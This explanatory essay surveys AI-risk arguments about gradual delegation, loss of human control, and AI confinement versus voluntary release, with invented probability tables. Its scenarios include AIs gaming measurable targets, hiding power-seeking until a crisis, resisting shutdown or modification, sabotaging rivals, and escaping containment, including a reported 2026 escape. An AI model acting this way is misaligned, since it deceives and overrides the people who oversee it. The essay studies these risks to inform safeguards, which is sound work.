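People who stop doing a job forget how to do it, and this can happen to a whole society as well as to a single reviewer. In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn to navigate by the stars, because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because it feared that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. Bringing them back was fairly easy because the skill had survived elsewhere, for instance at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it.

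Delegation would be harder to reverse if everyone delegated at once. A single hospital that leaves diagnosis to an AI and regrets it can hire doctors from other hospitals. That would not work if every hospital had left diagnosis to an AI for forty years, because nearly every doctor who once worked without the AI would have retired, and few people would be left to train new ones.

Even skilled staff cannot run some systems by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Engineers restored the supply within hours by going to the substations and closing the switches manually. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls. A future grid in which an AI balances millions of home batteries every second might be built without them. Its owners could go back only to a simpler grid that supplied less power, and this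 would become more disruptive as more homes and factories came to depend on the extra power.

A company or country that takes power back from its AI systems may lose out to rivals that do not. In the mid-1990s LIFFE, a London exchange where traders shouted orders across a floor, dominated trading in futures on German government bonds. A German exchange offered electronic trading in a nearly identical contract at lower cost. LIFFE kept its trading floor, lost almost all of this business by the end of 1998, and then switched to electronic trading. LIFFE had refused to automate rather than reversed automation, but a firm that went back to slower methods would face the same problem.

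Firms do reverse automation when it disappoints them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. In 2025 its chief executive said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again, although it kept the assistant. Klarna did this because its own customers were unhappy. It would have had much less reason to do so if the AI had served customers well but endangered everyone else. In that case, giving up the AI would have put Klarna at a disadvantage unless an agreement or a law also bound its rivals.

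An AI can also influence the people who would decide whether to take power back from it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many ChatGPT users had become attached to the model. They protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o tried to save itself. A government that wanted to rely less on AI might face similar opposition from far more people, and its own analysts might be using AI to estimate what the change would cost.

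Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, combined several of these obstacles in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined that people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the system could clearly stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement. He said that almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, loosely including AIs, would oppose undoing it. Dependence alone does not imply such opposition, as with people's dependence on a fertilizer factory, so his claim also requires an argument about what the AIs would want.

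### When dependence becomes dangerous

People could depend on AI permanently and still live well. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguished three things that people might suffer if AI systems became powerful:

- Domination means that AIs hold illegitimate power over what people do.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they cannot get food or shelter.
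- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

The domestic animals in Butler's letter are comfortable but have no influence over civilization. Many people would object strongly to living like that, but it would not meet the survey's definition of a catastrophe, which is at least ten million deaths.

Part of Bales's analysis of AIs that seize power also applies to delegation. He pointed out that one party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can also do more with their lives. Similarly, a hospital run well by an AI could leave its patients with more power over their own lives, even if people could no longer run the hospital.

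Delegation would become catastrophic if the AIs' aims diverged from people's. Sotala and Yampolskiy relied on an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that some kinds of behaviour are useful for almost any goal. An AI whose only goal is to make steel can make more with more electricity, and none if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire power stations and prevent a shutdown, although nobody gave it either aim. If people had already put it in charge of the power stations, it would need to do little to acquire them.

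The argument is much weaker for limited goals. Bales contrasts a trading system that tries to make as much money as possible with one that must advise on a single trade within the next minute. The second has hardly any use for control over civilization. He considers it an open question which kind of goal AIs would develop, and the survey's conclusion depends on the answer.

Competition could also produce a catastrophe without any AI turning against people. In a passage that Joy quotes, Moravec described robotic industries competing for matter, energy and space until prices rose beyond human reach. Someone with an income of $30,000 a year can afford food, energy and housing that cost $15,000. If automated companies bid their price up to $60,000 and her income stays the same, she can no longer afford them, even though no company has broken the law or meant her any harm. Butler's machines would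 have had a reason to keep her alive because they needed her labour, but robots that can build and repair one another would not need it.

### Decisive and major advantage

Bostrom had concentrated on what he called a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Sotala thought an AI would need less power than this to cause a catastrophe, because it could kill millions of people without being able to rule the rest. He defined a major strategic advantage as enough superiority "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society".

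An AI can have a major advantage without having a decisive one. For example, if an AI that managed the food supply of 300 million people stopped deliveries for two months, ten million of them might die, even if the army could eventually seize its computers and restore the supply.

An AI might also have reason to act before it could win outright. Sotala considered several AIs with conflicting goals, each capable of taking over if it prepared for long enough. If an AI had a 5 percent chance of succeeding today, but a rival was catching up and would reduce that chance to 2 percent by next year, it would do better to act now. Its attempt would probably fail but could still kill a great many people. The turmoil could also weaken the institutions needed to contain the next AI, making a worse catastrophe more likely.

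Slow delegation can give AI systems either a major or a decisive advantage. In his first post of 2016, Sotala treated a gradual shift of power as a separate route and warned that an AI in control of large parts of society "might not remain docile forever". Two years later he classed his "gradual takeover" as a major advantage spread across many AIs. In another of his scenarios, Google follows the recommendations of an AI that officially only gives strategic advice. The company becomes too powerful for society to stop, code written by the AI secretly sabotages competing projects, and the AI gains a decisive advantage while still confined.

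The Google scenario requires much more than the gradual takeover, since one AI must pursue a hidden plan for years without anyone exposing it. A major advantage requires only that many people depend on a system that could fail or turn against them. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo used historical analogies to argue that one project could achieve a decisive advantage even if AI progressed gradually. He later added a note that the argument had "made a big mistake". The case that slow delegation would lead to a major advantage is therefore considerably stronger than the case that it would lead to a decisive one.

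### What Christiano, Critch and Kulveit added

The early texts said little about how a system that served people well for years would stop doing so. Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) proposed two ways. In the first, machine learning becomes very good at achieving goals people can measure, and these goals slowly displace what people care about. Reported crime, for instance, is much easier to measure than actual crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. Preventing 100 burglaries lowers the reported number by about 60, while discouraging 100 victims from reporting lowers it by 100. If police chiefs judge an AI by the reported number, it will choose discouraging victims over preventing burglaries.

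If the same thing happens in schools, companies and government departments, every report shows success while the results get worse. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, people then lack the information they need to intervene. But people have noticed and replaced misleading measures before, so Christiano's mechanism requires AIs to find new ways to satisfy the measures faster than people can improve them.

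His second mechanism produces a sudden breakdown. Training might by chance favour AIs that try to increase their own influence, much as natural selection favours organisms that spread. Such AIs would behave well as long as this earned them more responsibility, so they could build up a major advantage while everything seemed to be going well. During a war or another crisis, many of them might stop cooperating at about the same time, when people most needed them.

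Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, focused on the process that connects AIs rather than on individual AIs. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagined companies buying software to advise their managers, then letting it manage. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they can negotiate faster, and together they eventually produce everything they need. People receive cheap goods, and regulators lose track of how the companies operate. By the time the companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, nobody can stop them.

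No single company is essential to this process. If one keeps its human managers, a competitor takes its customers, and the outcome is the same. Making one company's AI safer would therefore achieve little unless the others followed.

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors extended the argument to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that institutions serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. A government funded mostly by taxes on wages loses most of its income in a general strike. If it taxes AI companies instead, and machines staff its offices and its army, a strike does it very little harm. Lobbying by companies that profit from replacing workers would weaken people's influence further.

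Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Many of these governments are not very accountable to their people, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway has always needed its citizens as teachers, soldiers and engineers, so it does not show what would happen if a state did not need them at all.

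### Would loyal assistants help people resist?

Kulveit's scenario allows for AIs loyal to their users, which critics see as its weak point. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and others argued that such AIs would start working on the problem themselves. A voter could ask her assistant whether a proposed law would reduce her influence twenty years from now, and it could explain the danger and help her organize against it. This expert help would do much to overcome the obstacles of complexity and influence.

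One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people who know about a danger cannot always escape it. He imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might all want to end the race and still fail, because better negotiators can also invent more sophisticated threats, and a government with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of being cheated. He was unsure about this, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together.

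Christiano and Critch had already disagreed about how much companies would gain by being ruthless. In a discussion of Critch's story, Christiano suggested that looking after human interests would cost a company very little, so ruthless competitors would gain only a tiny advantage. Critch thought the advantage could be much larger in the early stages. Suppose ruthless and considerate companies start out the same size, and the ruthless ones grow by 20 percent a year. After twenty years, the ruthless companies would be about 18 percent larger than considerate ones that grew by 19 percent a year, but nearly six times as large as considerate ones that grew by 10 percent.

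The economist Tyler Cowen questioned whether people had ever been in control, and he doubted that AIs in different countries would unite against them. The second doubt is reasonable, but Kulveit's argument does not depend on the AIs cooperating. Cowen is also right that nobody steers the world economy, but people have had considerable influence over it because companies had to satisfy them to get workers and customers.

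Bales suggested that people could ally with some AIs against others. An AI that risked retaliation might prefer to trade with people rather than use force. This is a good answer to the fear of a violent takeover, but a weaker one to the fear of slow impoverishment, which happens through trade. Kulveit's co-author compared people to monkeys whose forest lies next to a growing city. Loyal human representatives look after the monkeys' interests and invest money for them, but land prices keep rising until the monkeys have to sell the forest. Rent then uses up the money from the sale.

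People can strike as well as vote because their work is still needed, whereas the city never needed any work from the monkeys. Loyal assistants would be most useful to people while strikes and votes still worked.

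## What did voluntary release do to the case for confining AI?

If people might never be able to take power back from an AI, the obvious precaution is to confine it from the start. Several researchers studied confinement around 2010, mostly asking whether an AI could escape if it tried. According to the argument from voluntary release, confinement also depends on how long the owners want to keep the AI confined.

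### What confinement was for

Confinement would let people use a powerful AI before they knew how to make it safe. A laboratory could ask a confined AI for a better battery, check the design and build it, without trusting the AI with any money or machinery. The staff could also study how the AI behaved while its mistakes could do little harm.

Roman Yampolskiy tried to formalize the idea of confining AI in 2012. As Sotala and Yampolskiy recount, he drew on computer security, where researchers had long looked for ways to stop programs from leaking the data they handle.

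In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle AI. They noted that making a superintelligent AI safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected, and found that even the narrower problem of controlling an oracle posed considerable challenges.

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed keeping an AI in a simulated world, where people could watch it and, in Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, make sure it was safe to release into the real one. The plan therefore assumed that a safe AI would be released. The simulation was a test, and its value depended on whether the people watching could tell a safe AI from a dangerous one.

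Sotala observed in 2016 that writers on AI confinement had generally been cautious about claiming that people could contain a mind much smarter than their own against its will. He thought it might still be possible with careful design, if the AI had some motivation to stay contained and people added outside safeguards. The survey described a more pessimistic consensus, that outside constraints might give people more time with less advanced AGIs but were useless against truly superintelligent ones.

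A box that holds only the weaker AIs could still prevent a catastrophe. Sotala argued in 2018 that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, because a few "crucial capabilities", such as skill at cyberwarfare, might be enough. According to his chapter's abstract, these could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. If he was right, people may be able to confine some of the AIs that most need confining.

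### Three branches

In his 2016 post on autonomy, Sotala arranged the ways an AI could come to act on its own as a tree with three main branches:

- The AI escapes.
- Its owners release it, whether for profit, on principle, because they trust it or because they are desperate.
- The AI stays contained, but people follow its advice so routinely that it is in control anyway.

A perfect box stops the AI from escaping, but it does not stop an owner who decides to release it. It also lets the AI's advice through, because the owners built the box to receive that advice safely. Sotala concluded that ways of confining an AI were not enough on their own to remove the danger, "even if we knew that those ways worked".

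The third branch can also leave owners unable to correct a fault in an AI that is still confined. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a confined AI might gain enough influence among people to prevent them from resetting or modifying it, and that people might lose the ability to do so just by coming to rely on it.

### Why owners would open a strong box

An AI that can act freely can usually do more for its owners than a confined one. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected this to make it less likely that everyone would adopt such constraints. Yampolskiy's own proposal for talking to a confined AI shows how much owners can give up by confining it. He suggested limiting people to "safe questions", meaning ones a human could eventually answer without the AI's help.

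A researcher with two possible cures for cancer could ask which to pursue first. If each takes five years to test and only one works, a correct answer saves her five years if she would have started with the wrong one. She would have found the working cure eventually, so the AI only speeds her up. But under this rule she may not ask for a cure that no human could have discovered, and finding such cures might be the main reason to build a superintelligent AI.

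The same conflict applies to what the AI is allowed to know. An AI that had never heard of human beings would be less likely to try to manipulate them, but the survey points out that it could also do far fewer tasks. It could hardly help anyone draft a law, for example, though it could perhaps design a turbine.

Suppose a drug company could earn $100 million a year from an AI that runs its research freely. It would earn $60 million if people had to review each of the AI's designs, and $10 million if the AI could answer only safe questions. The review requirement therefore costs the company $40 million a year, and the limit to safe questions costs it $90 million. Stricter confinement gives the company a stronger reason to release the AI.

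The rule has exceptions. Some restrictions cost very little, such as denying a bridge-designing AI access to the company's bank account. Owners also weigh the money against the danger, and $90 million is a poor reason to open a box if opening it might destroy the company. Owners who choose a very strong box probably choose it because they are unusually worried. They are most likely to open it after years without problems, when the yearly cost is just as high but the danger seems smaller.

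Even an owner who never releases an AI can protect the world only from that one. If a laboratory keeps its AI confined for good, and a rival builds a similar one two years later and frees it, confinement has only delayed the danger by two years. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that confinement could solve the problem in general only if every successful AGI project adopted it, at least until someone developed a safe AGI.

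Karnofsky's tool proposal suggested a way around this. As the survey reports it, the first team to build such an AI could use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from creating an AGI. One team's caution would then be enough, but only because that team would have power over all its rivals. It would also have to gain and use that power on the advice of an AI it did not trust enough to release, which is close to Sotala's third branch on the largest possible scale.

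### How much would a perfect box help?

The effect of a perfect box depends on how likely each route is and how far the routes overlap. The following chances are invented, and each is the chance that an AI gains autonomy by that route:

| Route | Without a box that works | With a perfect box |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 10% | 0% |
| Release for profit | 30% | 30% |
| Release on principle | 5% | 5% |
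| Release through trust | 15% | 15% |
| Rule by advice | 20% | 20% |

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.59

A perfect box removes the first number from the product:

1 − (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.55

A box that no AI could escape lowers the chance of autonomy from 59 to 55 percent. The reduction is small because the box matters only if the AI would otherwise have escaped and would not have gained autonomy another way. The chance of that is 0.10 × 0.45, or about 4.5 percent. Doctors face the same problem when they cure one disease in very old patients, many of whom soon die of something else.

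The routes need not be independent, though. At one extreme, the less likely routes occur only when release for profit also occurs. At the other, no two routes ever occur together.

| How the routes overlap | Chance of autonomy without the box | With a perfect box |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 30% | 30% |
| Independent | 59% | 55% |
| Never together | 80% | 70% |

With these numbers, a perfect box therefore reduces the chance of autonomy by ten percentage points at most, and possibly by nothing.

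The box can make autonomy more likely if it gives the owners a stronger reason to release the AI. Suppose the routes to autonomy are independent, and a perfect box is so burdensome to work through that it raises the chance of release for profit from 30 to 40 percent. The chance that the AI gains autonomy by at least one route is then 61 percent, compared with 59 percent without the box. The box increases the overall chance of autonomy whenever it raises the chance of release for profit above 37 percent. A less burdensome box that stops most escapes might therefore do more good than a perfect one that makes the AI nearly useless.

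All of this depends on escape being fairly unlikely. If its chance were 60 percent instead of 10, a perfect box would cut the chance of autonomy from 82 to 55 percent, a large reduction. Containment failure also remains a possible route to autonomy. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and then broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who thinks that more capable AIs will escape more easily should put the chance of escape well above 10 percent and value good boxes more.

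These are also chances of autonomy rather than catastrophe, and the difference can change the conclusion. An AI that breaks out has already acted against its makers' wishes, while many of the AIs that people release will be harmless. Suppose half of all escapes lead to a catastrophe, but each of the other routes leads to one only 5 percent of the time. If the routes are independent, a perfect box then cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than half, from about 8 percent to about 3.5 percent, even though it barely changes how often AIs gain autonomy.

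If every route is equally dangerous, the box again looks much weaker. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe on each route, the box lowers the total risk only from 15 to 13 percent. Which case is closer to the truth depends largely on whether a dangerous AI would reveal itself by trying to escape. A dangerous AI that behaved well until its owners released it would be as dangerous as one that had broken out, and the owners would have had no warning.

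### Can a list of routes mislead?

Sotala listed several routes because he thought that concentrating on one scenario made people likely to miss the others. He also agreed with critics that very specific scenarios carry many "burdensome details".

But a list can also exaggerate the danger, partly because the routes share causes. If AI turns out to be much better than people at running companies, firms will have more reason to release it, developers will have more successes to base their trust on, and managers will follow its advice more readily. If it turns out to be mediocre, all three become less likely. Sotala stressed that his scenarios were not mutually exclusive. Someone who combines their chances as if they were independent will therefore usually get too high a total.

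Each route also has conditions of its own. A reader told Sotala on LessWrong that he had "left out a LOT of things", although the same reader admitted to having read the posts only briefly. The complaint is fair as far as it goes. For a company to release an AI for profit, for example:

1. The AI must do the work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Waiting for human approval must cost the company a significant amount.
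3. The law must allow the company to do without that approval.
4. Its managers must believe that a failure would not ruin them.

If each of these conditions has a 74 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is 0.74⁴, or 30 percent, the figure in the example. If each has a 60 percent chance, the chance of all four falls to 13 percent, and the chance of autonomy by any route without a box falls from 59 to 49 percent. A modest disagreement about each condition therefore makes a large difference to the chance of this route, but a smaller one to the total.

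The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* treats conjunctive and disjunctive arguments as simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C alone is true. In its examples from AI risk, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models the danger as six conditions that must all hold, while Nate Soares models it as many conditions, any one of which is enough. They could agree on every fact about AI and still choose different forms, because Carlsmith starts by asking what has to go wrong for a disaster to happen, and Soares starts by asking what has to go right to avoid one.

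A disjunctive argument can support optimism as easily as alarm. In the same LessWrong thread, Sotala joked that one could call his whole survey disjunctive if the options were the proposed ways of making AGI safe. If ten proposals each had an independent 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 65 percent. The two lists are not quite symmetrical, however, because a safety method that works still has to reach everyone who builds a dangerous AI, whereas a single release may be enough to cause a disaster.

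Splitting items can also make a list longer. The headings in Sotala's 2016 post list six routes to autonomy, counting the four motives for release separately. The table in Sotala's 2018 summary lists nine. Only one of the three additions, release by criminals or terrorists, is a new route. The other two come from splitting escape into social manipulation and technical weakness, and splitting trust into confidence that the AI is weak and confidence that its values are good.

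Splitting a route does no harm if people divide its probability too. But someone who gave trust 15 percent as a single route might give each of its two halves 10 percent, because each sounds plausible on its own. If the halves are independent, the estimated chance of release through trust rises to 19 percent without any new evidence. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described how people often judge the parts of a possibility to be more likely, when added together, than the whole.

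Later lists are much longer. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, collects several dozen ways AI could end civilization, from viruses that use narrow AI to wars between advanced AIs. They wrote that the sheer number of possible failures suggests there are more to come. That is a reasonable warning against thinking the list complete, but the list's length doesn't measure the total risk, because they left the relative probability of each risk to future work.

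### What the list is good for

A list can be useful without giving a probability. A shopkeeper who wants to prevent burglaries needs to know that the shop has a front door, a back door and a skylight, even if she doesn't know which one a burglar would choose. Discovering the skylight would teach her far more than an estimate that burglars have a 59 percent chance of getting in.

Turchin and Denkenberger's classification had the same purpose. They sorted risks partly by who or what would cause the disaster, because that shows whether prevention should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. They argued that some risks had become "orphaned", meaning that earlier writers had described them but current research ignored them, sometimes only because other risks were more fashionable. A long list helps people notice such gaps.

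The different routes to release in Sotala's tree call for different safeguards. Security engineers can work on preventing escape, but they can do little about a board of directors that wants more profit. Preventing release for profit requires rules that also bind competitors. Release by people who trust the AI calls for better tests. Release on principle or in desperation calls for limits on what any one person can do alone. To keep a confined AI from ruling through its advice, an organization needs people who can work out an alternative to the AI's plan. A government that spent its whole safety budget on confinement would have nothing left for these other measures.

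When several routes share a cause, they are easier to defend against, even though their probabilities are harder to calculate. If the hope of profit encourages a company to release its AI, believe flattering test results and follow the AI's advice without checking, making the company pay for any harm could weaken all three tendencies. Defenders who know how the routes overlap may therefore need fewer measures than there are routes.

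They may not need to treat all the items equally either. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that accidents typically combine errors at several levels, from weak regulation to careless operators, as at Chernobyl. But they add that most accidents have one main contributor and recommend concentrating prevention there. With the invented numbers, that would mean starting with release for profit. Cutting its probability from 30 to 10 percent would lower the chance of autonomy from 59 to 48 percent, more than twice the improvement from a perfect box.

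### A first line of defence

Sotala and Yampolskiy still called confinement valuable as "a first line of defense", since an early AGI might be limited enough for even a simple box to hold it. They considered oracles a useful "stepping stone" towards AGIs that people could safely allow to act freely.

Both descriptions treat confinement as temporary. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that, in the long run, people would need to be able to guarantee the safety of AGIs that act freely. They therefore put more hope in methods for an AI to learn human values, though they conceded that these methods might prove intractable.

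Voluntary release most changed the argument about what researchers should work on first. If the owners will probably open the box themselves, the AI has to be safe without it, and the box is useful mainly for the time it gives people to achieve that. Researchers could reasonably work on stronger boxes and leave the AI's goals for later if escape were the only danger. A laboratory that confines its AI for five years but spends them selling its answers, instead of learning how to make it safe, may be no better prepared to release it than on the first day.

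The conclusion is weaker if release is easier to prevent than Sotala and Yampolskiy assumed. Few organizations can build the most capable systems, so governments have few to monitor, and a law that kept all such systems confined would make one laboratory's caution much less futile. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general but doubted that it would be easy, because a single uncooperative country might defeat it.

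Confinement also takes preparation. Developers can add some safeguards to an AGI that wasn't designed to be confined, but the survey warns that these are much less reliable than safeguards for one that was. A laboratory that wants dependable confinement therefore has to pay for it during development, before anyone knows whether the AI will be dangerous and while competitors may be spending their money on making their own AIs more capable.
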